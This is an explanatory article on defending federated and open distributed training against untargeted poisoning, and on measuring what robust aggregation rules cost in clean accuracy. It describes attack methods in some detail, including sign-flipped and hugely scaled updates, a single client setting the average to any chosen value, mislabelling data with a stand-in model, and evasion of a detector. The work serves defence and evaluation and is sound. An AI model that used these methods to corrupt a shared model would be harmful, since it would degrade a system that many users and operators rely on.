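# Defending distributed training against untargeted poisoning, and what the defence costs in accuracy

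## How models are trained across many clients, and how untargeted poisoning harms them

Distributed training uses many machines to train one machine-learning model. Usually each machine (a client) computes a proposed change to the model from the data it holds, and a server combines the proposals. The clients may be phones, hospitals or graphics cards in strangers' homes, and the server often cannot check what they did. Some clients can therefore poison the model by sending changes that damage it. In untargeted poisoning, the attackers aim to lower the model's accuracy on every kind of input. Most defences limit the influence of changes that look unusual. Honest clients send unusual changes too, and limiting their influence can make the model less accurate even when nobody attacks.

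### One round of training

The best-known form of distributed training is federated learning, in which the training data never leave the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because photos and typed messages make good training data but few people want them on a company's server. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk prediction among the systems that use federated learning.

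Training runs in rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The server picks the clients for the round. With phones, it draws a sample from those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each of them the current shared model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), written *w*.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data, usually for a few passes, and ends up with slightly different parameters $w_k$.
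4. Each client sends back its update, the difference $u_k = w_k - w$.
5. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training across phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round. At least one device in twenty drops out before the round finishes.

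With *n* clients in the round, and $m_k$ training examples on client *k*, the averaging step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{m_k}{M}\, u_k, \qquad M = m_1 + \dots + m_n .$$

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves. At η = 1, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models. McMahan and colleagues weight by $m_k$ so that every training example counts equally. The unweighted version replaces $m_k/M$ with $1/n$ so that every client counts equally. Weighting by $m_k$ affects security because a client's influence grows with the amount of data it claims to have. The server never sees the data, so it must either trust the claimed amount or cap it.

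If each client takes a single gradient step (a small move in the direction that most reduces its error) on all of its data, the weighted average of the clients' parameters exactly equals the result of one gradient step on the pooled data. With many local steps, this equality no longer holds, so the case for averaging rests on experiments. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either original model. Step 2 gives clients that common starting point in every round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) has since applied averaging to a far larger model, a language model with 72 billion parameters, with participants taking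 30 local steps between averages.

### Phones, institutions and strangers' graphics cards

Federated learning has two main settings. Cross-device training runs on thousands to billions of phones and similar devices. The server usually cannot address a particular device, and each device will probably take part only once. Cross-silo training joins organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that want a common model but are not allowed to pool their records. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of clients at 2 to 100. These clients have known identities and take part in most rounds.

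One malicious phone among millions has almost no influence on the model, but one malicious hospital among ten contributes a tenth of an unweighted average in every round. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) argues that an attacker is less likely to get control of an organisation than of a phone, and Shejwalkar and colleagues add that organisations are bound by contracts and have professionals maintaining their software. Both are judgements about how likely a compromise is, and a compromised hospital could still do just as much harm.

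Data-parallel training on untrusted machines is similar, except that the project assigns the training data, which matters a great deal for defence. In data parallelism, the ordinary datacenter technique, every machine holds a copy of the model, works on a different batch of data, and shares its gradients with the rest. Recent projects have opened this to anyone with suitable hardware. Participants with at least eight high-end graphics processors each could join and leave freely while Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The project assigns each participant a portion of a shared text collection. A validator scores the updates and selects those that go into the round, and every participant then computes the same plain average of them.

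Because the organisers know what data each client should have used, they can shuffle it, which makes honest updates resemble one another, and they can test updates against it. A server can do neither when the training data is private messages. To test an update, the Covenant validator compares how much it improves the model on the client's assigned text and on other text, and gives it a negative score if it helps more on the other text.

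Some open runs split the model as well as the data. In *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), 330 contributor machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Each machine held only one of seven consecutive stages and passed intermediate results to the next. Machines that hold the same stage still average their parameters, so the problem of combining contributions remains. Attackers can also exploit the hand-over between stages, and *SENTINEL* (2026) covers the attacks specific to this design.

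### Which inputs does the attacker want wrong?

The main kinds of poisoning differ in which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. An untargeted attack aims at all inputs. A targeted attack aims at a particular set, such as ten chosen photographs or every image of one class. A backdoor attack aims at any input with a certain feature. The attacker may add this feature, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, or it may occur naturally. Avent and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies every green car as a bird.

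Terms vary between authors. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" for the same thing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes untargeted poisoning as an attack on availability, because a model that is wrong about everything is as useless as one that is switched off. It classes targeted and backdoor poisoning as attacks on integrity. The categories also overlap. An attacker might want the model to fail for everyone except a small group of users, which is nearly untargeted. A backdoor whose trigger appears in every test image is untargeted in effect.

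An untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy, so it has to show up there, unlike a backdoor, which leaves overall accuracy almost intact. NIST therefore says that untargeted attacks can usually be detected by monitoring standard performance measures. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that they can go unnoticed for a long time. Both are probably right, but about attacks of different strength. NIST has a large drop in mind. A loss of two percentage points is harder to recognise as an attack, because an operator who has never trained the same model without the attacker has nothing to compare it with and may blame the data or the settings.

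### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker can get a bad update to the server in two ways. The first is data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a client's training data, and the client's software then trains on it as normal and produces a harmful update. In the simplest example, label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of the training images but not the images themselves. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes three variants: replace each label with a random one, replace it with one fixed label, or invert the numbering, so that with digits 0 to 9 a picture of a 3 gets the label 6.

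In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. The standard simple case is sign flipping, in which the client computes its honest update *u* but sends −λ*u*, where λ is a positive number the attacker chooses. The sent update points in the opposite direction to the change that would fit the model to the client's data.

How much harm this does to a plain average depends heavily on λ. Suppose that all *n* clients have the same honest update *u*, and that *f* of them flip it. The average becomes

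$$\frac{(n-f) - \lambda f}{n}\; u .$$

With 10 flippers among 100 clients and λ = 1, the average is 0.8*u*, so the model still moves in the right direction, but a fifth more slowly. It moves backwards once λ exceeds 9. An attacker with few clients therefore has to send large updates to do much damage to a plain average this way, and large updates are easy to notice.

Data poisoning always reaches the server as a changed update, so a defence that withstands every possible update also withstands poisoned data. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger, meaning that poisoned data cannot reproduce every harmful update, but they knew of no proof. Experiments also suggest that model poisoning is stronger. In simulations from 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked plain averaging on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset on which the model reached 83.4% accuracy without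 an attack. Data poisoning by 0.1% of the clients lowered accuracy to 81.4%, while model poisoning by only 0.01% of the clients lowered it to 73.4%.

Data poisoning may still be at least as serious a worry in some settings. Feeding false data to an app takes much less skill than rewriting the software that computes its updates, and Avent and colleagues expect that many more clients could do it.

### What one update can do to a plain average

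Among the *n* clients, let one be malicious and free to send any vector *v*. It wants the average to come out as some vector *U* of its choice. It sends

$$v = nU - (u_1 + \dots + u_{n-1}), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{u_1 + \dots + u_{n-1} + v}{n} = U .$$

A single malicious client can set the average of all the clients' updates to any value it chooses. If nine honest clients each send +1 for some parameter, an attacker who wants the average to be −5 can send −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that this works against every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, so weighting clients by how much data they have doesn't prevent it. By repeating the attack in every round, the client can keep training from converging.

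An attacker can set the average to exactly the value it wants if it knows what the other clients are sending and can send an update of any size. Blanchard and colleagues assume both. Without that knowledge, the attacker can't choose where the average lands, but a large enough update still moves it far from where it should be. Limiting the size of updates prevents this. If the server shrinks every update to a length of at most *c*, replacing one of *n* honest updates with a malicious one moves the average by at most 2*c*/*n*. The Covenant-72B run uses a similar safeguard. It keeps the plain average but rescales each contribution relative to the median length, so that no single participant can dominate.

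Shejwalkar and colleagues found that plain averaging converged in their simulations of cross-device training with malicious clients. They therefore dispute the conclusion, which others drew from results like this one, that it cannot converge if even one client is malicious. Their finding is consistent with the algebra, which describes a single round that includes the attacker. If a server samples 50 clients a round and one client in ten thousand is malicious, only about one round in 200 contains a malicious update. A malicious client in cross-silo training is present in nearly every round, so its effect is not diluted in this way. The results that Shejwalkar and colleagues count as convergence include the ten-point loss on FEMNIST. With the same share of malicious clients, they also include a nine-point loss on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and a loss of under four points on CIFAR10,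 a set of small photographs in ten classes.

### Faults and attacks under one name

In distributed computing, a machine that may output anything is called Byzantine. A Byzantine client may be malicious or merely broken, and the theory of robust training treats both cases the same way. The defence should tolerate a fixed number *f* of Byzantine clients among the *n* in a round, whatever those clients send.

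Machines fail often enough during training to deserve attention. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,384 graphics processors, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from processor or memory faults. Faults that produce a wrong update on time are worse than crashes because they are harder to notice. For example, a bug in a phone app may invert the pixels of every photo before training, or a user may mislabel data by repeatedly tapping the wrong button. Avent and colleagues describe such failures as mild forms of poisoning, less damaging than an attack but potentially more frequent.

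There are two reasons to treat attacks and failures together. First, the server cannot tell intent from the vector it receives. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that untargeted attacks and arbitrary failures are indistinguishable from the point of view of detection. Second, a guarantee against the worst possible behaviour covers every milder kind. The drawback is that a defender who plans for an all-knowing, coordinated adversary may give up more accuracy than necessary when the problem is a faulty camera.

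### An honest client that looks like an attacker

Blanchard and colleagues list bias in how data samples are distributed across machines as one cause of Byzantine failure, and their guarantees assume that honest updates are independent draws from one common distribution. Calling such bias a failure is fair in a datacenter, where the operator should have shuffled the data, but on phones it is normal. McMahan and colleagues include it in their definition of the problem. Each user's data reflect that user, so no client's data represent the whole population, and some clients have far more data than others. These differences are called heterogeneity.

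In a hypothetical keyboard model, a single parameter governs whether it suggests "match" or "ward" after "see you at the". Nine of the ten clients in a round belong to football fans, and each sends an update of +1 for that parameter, towards "match". The tenth belongs to a nurse, and it sends −1, towards "ward". She is honest and her phone works properly. If a malicious football fan took her place and flipped the sign of his update, he would also send −1.

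In both cases the server receives nine values of +1 and one of −1. Averaging all ten gives 0.8, and dropping the −1 first gives 1. Dropping it is correct if the tenth client is the attacker, but if it is the nurse, the server discards the round's only evidence of how nurses write, and the model will serve them worse. Real updates have millions of coordinates or more, so the nurse's and the attacker's would differ somewhere. But which coordinates differ isn't known in advance, and an attacker who can see honest updates can shape his own to match their typical size and spread.

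Untargeted poisoning is difficult to defend against mainly because an unusual honest update can look like a poisoned one. Avent and colleagues warned that robust methods tend to discard updates far from the median, while federated learning can bring in a long tail of unusual users who "may be mistaken for noisy model updates".

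## Measuring what a defence saves and what it costs

A defence protects the model when it drops an attacker's update, but makes the model worse when it drops an honest client's. To weigh the two effects, an evaluator has to train the model with plain averaging and with the defence, each with and without an attack. The data, clients and number of rounds should be the same in all four runs.

Let $P_0$ be the accuracy of plain averaging with no attack and $P_1$ its accuracy under attack. Let $D_0$ and $D_1$ be the same two accuracies with the defence switched on. Then, in percentage points,

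$$\text{clean cost} = P_0 - D_0, \qquad \text{accuracy saved} = D_1 - P_1,$$

$$\text{attack impact} = D_0 - D_1 \ \text{ with the defence, or } \ P_0 - P_1 \ \text{ without it.}$$

The clean cost is the price of the defence when nobody attacks. The attack impact compares one system with itself, attacked and left alone. The accuracy saved compares two systems under the same attack. All the numbers in this table are invented:

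| | No attack | Under attack | Attack impact | Clean cost | Accuracy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86 | 60 | 26 | – | – |
| Defence A | 84 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Defence B | 85.5 | 74 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 14 |

The accuracy saved equals the reduction in attack impact minus the clean cost. For A, that is (26 − 4) − 2 = 20.

### What a low attack impact can hide

A server that ignored every update would have an attack impact of zero, but its model would never learn anything. Suppose, more realistically, that a defence scores 62 with no attack and 61 under attack. Its attack impact is one point, better than A's or B's, but it saves only one point under attack and loses 24 without one. It would still rank first in a paper that reported only the defended system's attack impact. Real rules can lose this much accuracy. In a 2021 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a rule called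 Krum reached 46.9% on CIFAR10 with no attack, against 86.6% for plain averaging.

Three of the four measurements are not enough to work out how much accuracy a defence loses when there is no attack. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports a clean reference of 84%. When a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, plain averaging reaches about 65–68%, and a robust rule reaches 76.7% under the same attack. The rule therefore saves roughly 9 to 12 points but ends 7.3 points below the clean reference, and these three numbers aren't enough to tell how much of that gap the attack caused and how much accuracy the rule would have lost anyway. Readers also can't work out the no-attack loss for any one defence from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, because its defence tables average each defence over the attacks, while its no-attack column averages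 over the defences.

The term "clean accuracy" can also mislead. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) reports it under five attacks with 20% malicious clients, using "clean" to mean that the test images carry no backdoor trigger. The 70.6% it gives for one robust rule is therefore an accuracy under attack ($D_1$). Subtracting that figure from plain averaging's no-attack accuracy would greatly overstate how much accuracy the rule loses when there is no attack.

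*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mostly applies the term "robustness tax" to runs under attack, rather than to the accuracy a defence loses when there is no attack. With three of ten clients attacking on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, plain averaging, which has no defence, scored 35.5%. Two established robust rules scored 23.4% and 20.2%, so their accuracy saved was negative. The paper's own method, FedTether, scored 35.3%, so it avoided the "tax" but saved no accuracy against this attack.

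Papers also measure attack impact in different units. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the drop in accuracy in percentage points, whereas *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) divides that drop by the accuracy without attack. In the invented example, plain averaging's loss of 26 points would be 30% by the second measure.

### How likely an attack must be before a defence pays

Suppose an attack hits a training run with probability *p*. With probability *p* the defence gains the accuracy saved, *S*, and with probability 1 − *p* it loses the clean cost, *C*. It raises expected accuracy when

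$$pS > (1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+S} .$$

The threshold is 2/(2 + 20), or about 9%, for A and 0.5/(0.5 + 14), or about 3%, for B. If *S* is zero or negative, the defence is never worth using, however likely the attack.

The same calculation works for comparing the two defences. Choosing A over B loses 1.5 points without an attack and gains 6 under attack, so A is better when the probability of attack is above 1.5/(1.5 + 6), or 20%. An operator who can use either should use plain averaging when that probability is below about 3%, B from there up to 20%, and A above 20%. A's 9% threshold against plain averaging matters only if B is unavailable.

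The hardest input to obtain is *p*, and most operators will have to guess it. The calculation is still useful because it shows how accurate the guess has to be. An operator who believes the risk is between 5% and 15% can choose B without narrowing that range.

It also treats every point of accuracy as equally valuable. Users may not notice a drop from 86% to 84%, while a medical model at 60% may be unusable, which favours the defence. But the two points of accuracy that the defence loses when there is no attack may fall entirely on a small group that the model already served badly. Detection also matters, because an operator who notices a 26-point drop will probably stop and retrain, losing time and computing power but never releasing the bad model.

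Finally, the attacker may adapt to the defence. A's score of 80 was measured against the attack in the test. If an attacker who knows about A can push that score down to 70, the accuracy saved halves to 10 points and the break-even threshold rises to 2/12, about 17%. Because the threshold depends on the attack, it's worth recalculating for the strongest one available. The defence may also change *p* by deterring some attackers.

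### Peak accuracy or final accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate attack impact from the highest accuracy each run reaches in any round. For example, an attacked model might peak at 82% by round 300 and then fall to 55% by the last round. If the unattacked model peaks at 84% and stays there, the attack impact is 2 points when calculated from peak accuracy and 29 points when calculated from final accuracy.

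Reporting peak accuracy makes sense if the server can recognise the best round and keep that version of the model. This requires trustworthy test data, which many federated servers don't have. An evaluator who picks the best round using the test set gives the system information that an operator would lack. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate the model's true accuracy, especially when accuracy swings widely from round to round. An attacker who waits until the model has peaked would appear to do no harm.

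*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmarking library that uses peak accuracy more strictly. It runs each attack on the user's list, records the highest test accuracy in each run, and reports the lowest of those peaks. Reporting the lowest peak accounts for a real attacker picking the attack that works best, but it still ignores any accuracy lost after the peak. Averaging over attacks, as Zhang and colleagues do, can hide a complete failure. For example, a defence that scores 85% against each of seven attacks and 10% against an eighth averages about 76%. Reporting both the final and peak accuracy for each attack would settle most of these doubts.

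### Seeds, tuning and the number of attackers

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters and which clients the server samples. Three seeds per setting is common, and both González and colleagues' sample configuration and *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* use three. That may be enough to show a saving of 20 points, but it is too few to measure a half-point loss in clean accuracy. If accuracies vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points, nearly as large as B's entire loss. Using the same seeds for both systems helps because some of the random variation cancels out.

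*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports a spread with each accuracy, which helps readers judge whether a difference is meaningful. In one test with a tenth of the clients malicious, plain averaging scored 41.39 ± 0.06 and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter separately, scored 41.28 ± 0.55. Those numbers don't show whether the median helped or hurt. A large spread can also show that a defence is unstable. In *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, the Multi-Krum rule scored 22.5 ± 13.8 when 15 of 50 clients were malicious and the server sampled 20 clients each round. The authors attribute the instability to the changing number of attackers in each sample.

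Tuning can change the result more than the defence does. A learning rate chosen for plain averaging may be too high for a rule that discards many updates, and using it for both then overstates how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues found that some defences with strict filters converged slowly on heterogeneous data and needed a lower rate. Tuning only the defence understates the loss. Plain averaging and the defence should get the same tuning effort, on data kept apart from the final test. For several of their datasets, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, pooled the clients' validation data to choose settings and used separate test data for the scores. They also show how much the training method matters. An earlier study had trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 2,000 rounds of single gradient steps, and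 an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging and careful settings, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96%.

On some datasets, an attack can reduce accuracy so little that a defence has almost nothing to save. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, which removes the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST but by as much as 50 points on CIFAR10. About 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed relied on MNIST alone.

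Baseline accuracy can differ even within one paper. The ten-point loss on FEMNIST from model poisoning by 0.01% of clients comes from the introduction to Shejwalkar and colleagues' 2021 paper. In the results section, clean accuracy is 82.3%, about a point lower than in the introduction, and poisoning by the same share of clients causes a loss of only about two points. The ten-point figure is therefore weak evidence on its own.

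Many defences also require an estimate of the number of Byzantine clients, and an evaluator who supplies the true number gives them an advantage. Let $\hat f$ be the number the operator plans for and $f$ the number actually present. If $\hat f < f$, the protection can fail completely. For example, a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end still includes a huge value if two attackers each send one.

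If $\hat f$ is too large, the defence discards more honest information than it has to. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, measure a rule's error as the squared distance between its output and the honest average, relative to the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. They prove that for any rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ attackers, the worst-case error is at least

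$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

With 20 clients and no attackers, this is 2/18, or 0.11, when the operator plans for two attackers, and 8/12, or 0.67, when the operator plans for eight. The bound doesn't convert directly into points of accuracy, and it matters little when the honest updates agree, because it is relative to their spread. But it does show that the accuracy lost when there are no attackers depends on $\hat f$, the number the operator plans for, so a figure for that loss means little if $\hat f$ isn't reported.

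The clean run must therefore use the same $\hat f$ as the attacked run. If the evaluator sets it to zero, the true number of attackers in the clean run, the trimmed mean removes nothing and becomes the plain average, so the measured accuracy loss is zero by construction. Khan and colleagues describe the trimmed mean as discarding as many extreme values as there are compromised clients, which could lead an evaluator to make this mistake. In a code example by González and colleagues, one variable sets both the number of attackers and the number of values the rule trims from each end. Their sample configuration for a full experiment tests one to four attackers and two robust rules, so a user would have to add both zero attackers and plain averaging to measure the accuracy loss without an attack.

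### When a defence excludes the wrong clients

Some defences decide which clients to exclude and then average the rest. They can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an honest client that the defence excludes, and a false negative is a malicious client that it keeps. The rates are

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{honest clients excluded}}{\text{all honest clients}}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{malicious clients kept}}{\text{all malicious clients}} .$$

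False negatives lower accuracy by letting poisoned updates into the average. If nothing limits the size of the updates, one missed attacker can ruin the average. False positives remove honest data and give any missed attackers a larger share of what remains. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a defence with an FNR of 25% keeps five attackers. At an FPR of 10% it also keeps 72 honest clients, so attackers make up 6.5% of the clients in the average. At an FPR of 50% it keeps only 40 honest clients, and the attackers' share rises to 11%.

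When nobody attacks, the defence's only errors are false positives, and their effect depends on which clients it excludes. Excluding a different tenth of the clients each round makes the average a little noisier, but the model still learns from everyone over time. If the defence excludes the same tenth every round, the model never learns from their data. If those clients hold a tenth of the test examples and accuracy on them falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by two points, the same loss as A causes without an attack, even though accuracy for the other clients is unchanged.

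The false positive rate (FPR), the share of honest clients excluded, and the false negative rate (FNR), the share of malicious clients kept, can each mislead when reported alone. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, which excludes clients whose updates differ from a prediction based on earlier rounds. On MNIST both rates were zero. On FEMNIST the FPR was also zero, but the FNR was 100% because the detector excluded nobody. Since 60 of the 300 clients were malicious, it classified 80% of clients correctly while giving no protection. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack to evade FLDetector. Under this attack, the detector missed attackers in all but one of the settings they tried and, in many cases, also removed honest clients.

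Even perfect detection wouldn't always restore the accuracy of the clean run. If the malicious clients hold useful data that they refuse to train on, that data is lost whether or not the server excludes them. A model trained only on the honest clients' data is a fairer benchmark for a detector. *FLShield* (2023) includes a target baseline, called FedOracle, alongside undefended averaging. Detection error rates can't replace accuracy measurements, because a missed attacker who sends almost honest updates does little damage.

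### Running a system without a clean baseline

An evaluator can run all four measurements in simulation. An operator usually trains only once, with real clients, and so has no clean run to compare against and could miss a small loss. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a FEMNIST model that would reach 85% accuracy but ends up between 78% and 82% under attack. They suggest that the provider would assume this lower accuracy was the best achievable, and that a competitor might gain from causing such a loss.

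Testing the model on held-out data, which the server never uses for training, reveals sudden damage. If accuracy falls by ten points between two rounds, the operator can go back to the earlier model and investigate. An attack that begins in the first round and continues steadily may cause no such fall, and the accuracy curve can look normal even though it levels off lower than it would have without the attack.

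Measuring a small loss in accuracy also requires a large test set. At 85% accuracy, a score on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a two-point loss is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.4 points. The examples must also resemble the clients' data, and Chen and colleagues point out that holding such data on the server can defeat the privacy purpose of federated learning.

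An operator can get a rough baseline by training a model on trusted clients alone, or by running the last release on the same test set as the new model. Neither gives the true clean accuracy. Trusted clients have less data, so their model may be worse than an attacked model trained on all clients, and the last release may have been trained under attack. But if a model trained on all clients does clearly worse than one trained on trusted clients alone, something is wrong with the data, the settings or the clients.

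In per-client monitoring, each client tests the shared model on its own data and reports the accuracy, which shows how a loss is distributed in a way the overall score can't. A loss spread over nearly all clients fits an untargeted attack or a bad setting, while a loss concentrated in a few suggests that the defence is discarding their updates, though telling these causes apart reliably takes further tests. Malicious clients can also send false reports, so a few low scores are weak evidence. Only two of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed evaluated clients individually, but González and colleagues' sample configuration does save per-client results. On phones, the same device may never return, so an operator would have to compare groups, such as users of one language, from one release to the next.

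## Estimating how many clients an attacker can control

Before training starts, the operator of a robust rule often has to choose how many Byzantine clients the rule should tolerate in each round. The choice depends on what share of all clients an attacker could control, which depends on what the attacker has to do to control each one.

### Access and knowledge

Shejwalkar and colleagues expect a data poisoner to control more clients than a model poisoner, because only the model poisoner has to break through the operating system's protections to change the software on someone else's phone.

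Access also determines what the attacker knows. The model an app uses day to day isn't the one in training, so a data poisoner never sees the shared model and must prepare the bad data once, in advance. A model poisoner sees the current shared model whenever the server picks one of its clients, and can design a new update each time. Shejwalkar and colleagues list eight combinations of access, knowledge and timing, and consider only these two realistic. In both, they assume the attacker knows the aggregation rule and the honest data on its own clients, but not other clients' data.

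Keeping the model's architecture secret may help a little against data poisoning. In one attack, the attacker trains a stand-in model and gives each image the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. The attack did less harm when the stand-in's architecture differed from the real model's.

### Research assumptions and production systems

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the settings in earlier papers on untargeted poisoning with those they considered practical:

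| | Earlier papers | Practical range |
|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50–100 | Thousands to ten billion devices, or 2–100 organisations |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction of devices, or all organisations |
| Compromised clients | 20–50% | Up to 0.1% for data poisoning, up to 0.01% for model poisoning |
| Poisoned examples per client | About an honest client's average | Up to 100 times that average |

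Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could do this. The 0.1% and 0.01% in its own ranges are expert judgements based on surveys and discussions among practitioners, not counts of compromised phones. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which gave them unusual knowledge of production systems and also a stake in the answer.

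### How often the server draws a compromised client

If a share *s* of all clients is compromised and the server draws *n* at random, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-s)^n .$$

With 50 clients a round, this gives:

| Compromised share | Chance per round | Expected rounds affected in 500 | In 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 24 | 244 |
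| 1% | 39.5% | 197 | 1,975 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 497 | 4,974 |

Most rounds contain no malicious clients if their share of all clients is one that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. They give this as the main reason training across devices survives poisoning. Earlier papers used larger shares, which put several malicious clients in practically every round.

### What the attacks did at small shares

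Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this on three datasets. For FEMNIST, they split the handwriting of 3,400 people into 34,000 simulated clients with about 20 images each, and drew 50 clients a round for 500 rounds. For the other two datasets they drew 25 clients a round, from 1,000 clients over 1,000 rounds for CIFAR10 and from 5,000 clients over 500 rounds for Purchase.

These populations are small for testing such low shares. A share of 0.01% is three or four of the FEMNIST clients, but only half a Purchase client and a tenth of a CIFAR10 client. The paper doesn't explain how its experiments simulated a fraction of a client.

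The manuscript that Shejwalkar and colleagues prepared for a 2022 IEEE security conference gives conflicting FEMNIST figures for plain averaging. In the introduction, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowers accuracy by two points and model poisoning lowers it by ten. In the results section, the losses are about five points and about two. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023), repeats the figures from the results section, which makes them somewhat more credible. Because the two sets of figures also differ on which attack does more harm, they are not evidence that model poisoning is stronger at these shares of clients.

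The results are more consistent for three robust rules: norm bounding, which limits the length of updates before averaging them; Multi-Krum, which averages only the updates closest to their neighbours; and the trimmed mean. At practical shares of compromised clients, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point with any of these rules on any of the three datasets. In most settings, the same was true when 1% of clients were compromised.

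Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm bounding lost less than five points. With 10% of clients compromised on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding, although in theory the trimmed mean tolerates up to 25%. They conclude that norm bounding, which takes hardly more computation than plain averaging, is enough for production systems. In their CIFAR10 test, norm bounding also did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

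### One bad update can still ruin a plain average

Shejwalkar and colleagues even describe plain averaging as highly robust at practical shares of compromised clients, but their own account of the attack makes this hard to accept. Against plain averaging, their model-poisoning attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰. They write that once the server selects a single compromised client, the attack prevents any further learning.

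If the server selects 50 clients a round and 0.01% of all clients are compromised, there is a 92% chance that it selects a compromised client at least once in 500 rounds, and a 50% chance by round 139. If one malicious update stops all further learning, about nine runs in ten would end with a useless model. The reported loss in accuracy can still be small because it is based on each run's peak accuracy. A two-point loss would then mean only that the model had learned most of what it could before the first attack.

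An operator could restore the previous version after each collapse, but with 0.1% of clients compromised, it would have to do so in about one round in 20. Norm bounding is much simpler. With 50 clients in a round, replacing one honest update with a malicious one moves the average by at most 4% of the length limit, and later honest rounds can correct the error.

The thesis shows what happens to final accuracy when attackers are common. Shejwalkar trained on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients, 25 in each round, for 2,000 rounds, and told the robust rules exactly how many attackers each round contained:

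| Malicious clients | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 20.5% | 25.6% |

With ten classes, random guessing would score 10% accuracy. The two robust rules lose almost no accuracy when the attacker controls 0.1% of clients, but they lose 26 to 29 points when the attacker controls 10%. An operator who misjudges this share by a factor of a hundred may therefore choose a defence that fails.

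### Limiting how much data each client uses

A data poisoner can't set its update directly, but it can make it larger by supplying more bad data. An honest FEMNIST client with 20 images takes ten steps if it trains in batches of ten for five passes. With the same settings, a client with 20,000 mislabelled images takes 10,000 steps, so its model can end up much further from the shared model. Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each poisoned client 20,000 examples on FEMNIST and Purchase and 50,000 on CIFAR10 in their main tests of plain averaging.

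They then varied how much data each compromised client held. When each held at most 100 times the honest average, data poisoning had a negligible effect on plain averaging, even with 10% of clients compromised. They therefore recommend capping each client's data as a simple and highly effective defence. The exact benefit is uncertain because their FEMNIST results for 20,000 images, or 1,000 times the average, are inconsistent. They call the effect negligible with up to 1% of clients compromised, but also report a five-point loss with 0.1% compromised.

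The app can enforce the cap on dataset size before training against a data poisoner, who hasn't changed the software, but a model poisoner can ignore it. The cap also doesn't help against the paper's data-poisoning attack on Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum discards the unusual updates that large poisoned datasets produce, so the attack works best with only about ten mislabelled images.

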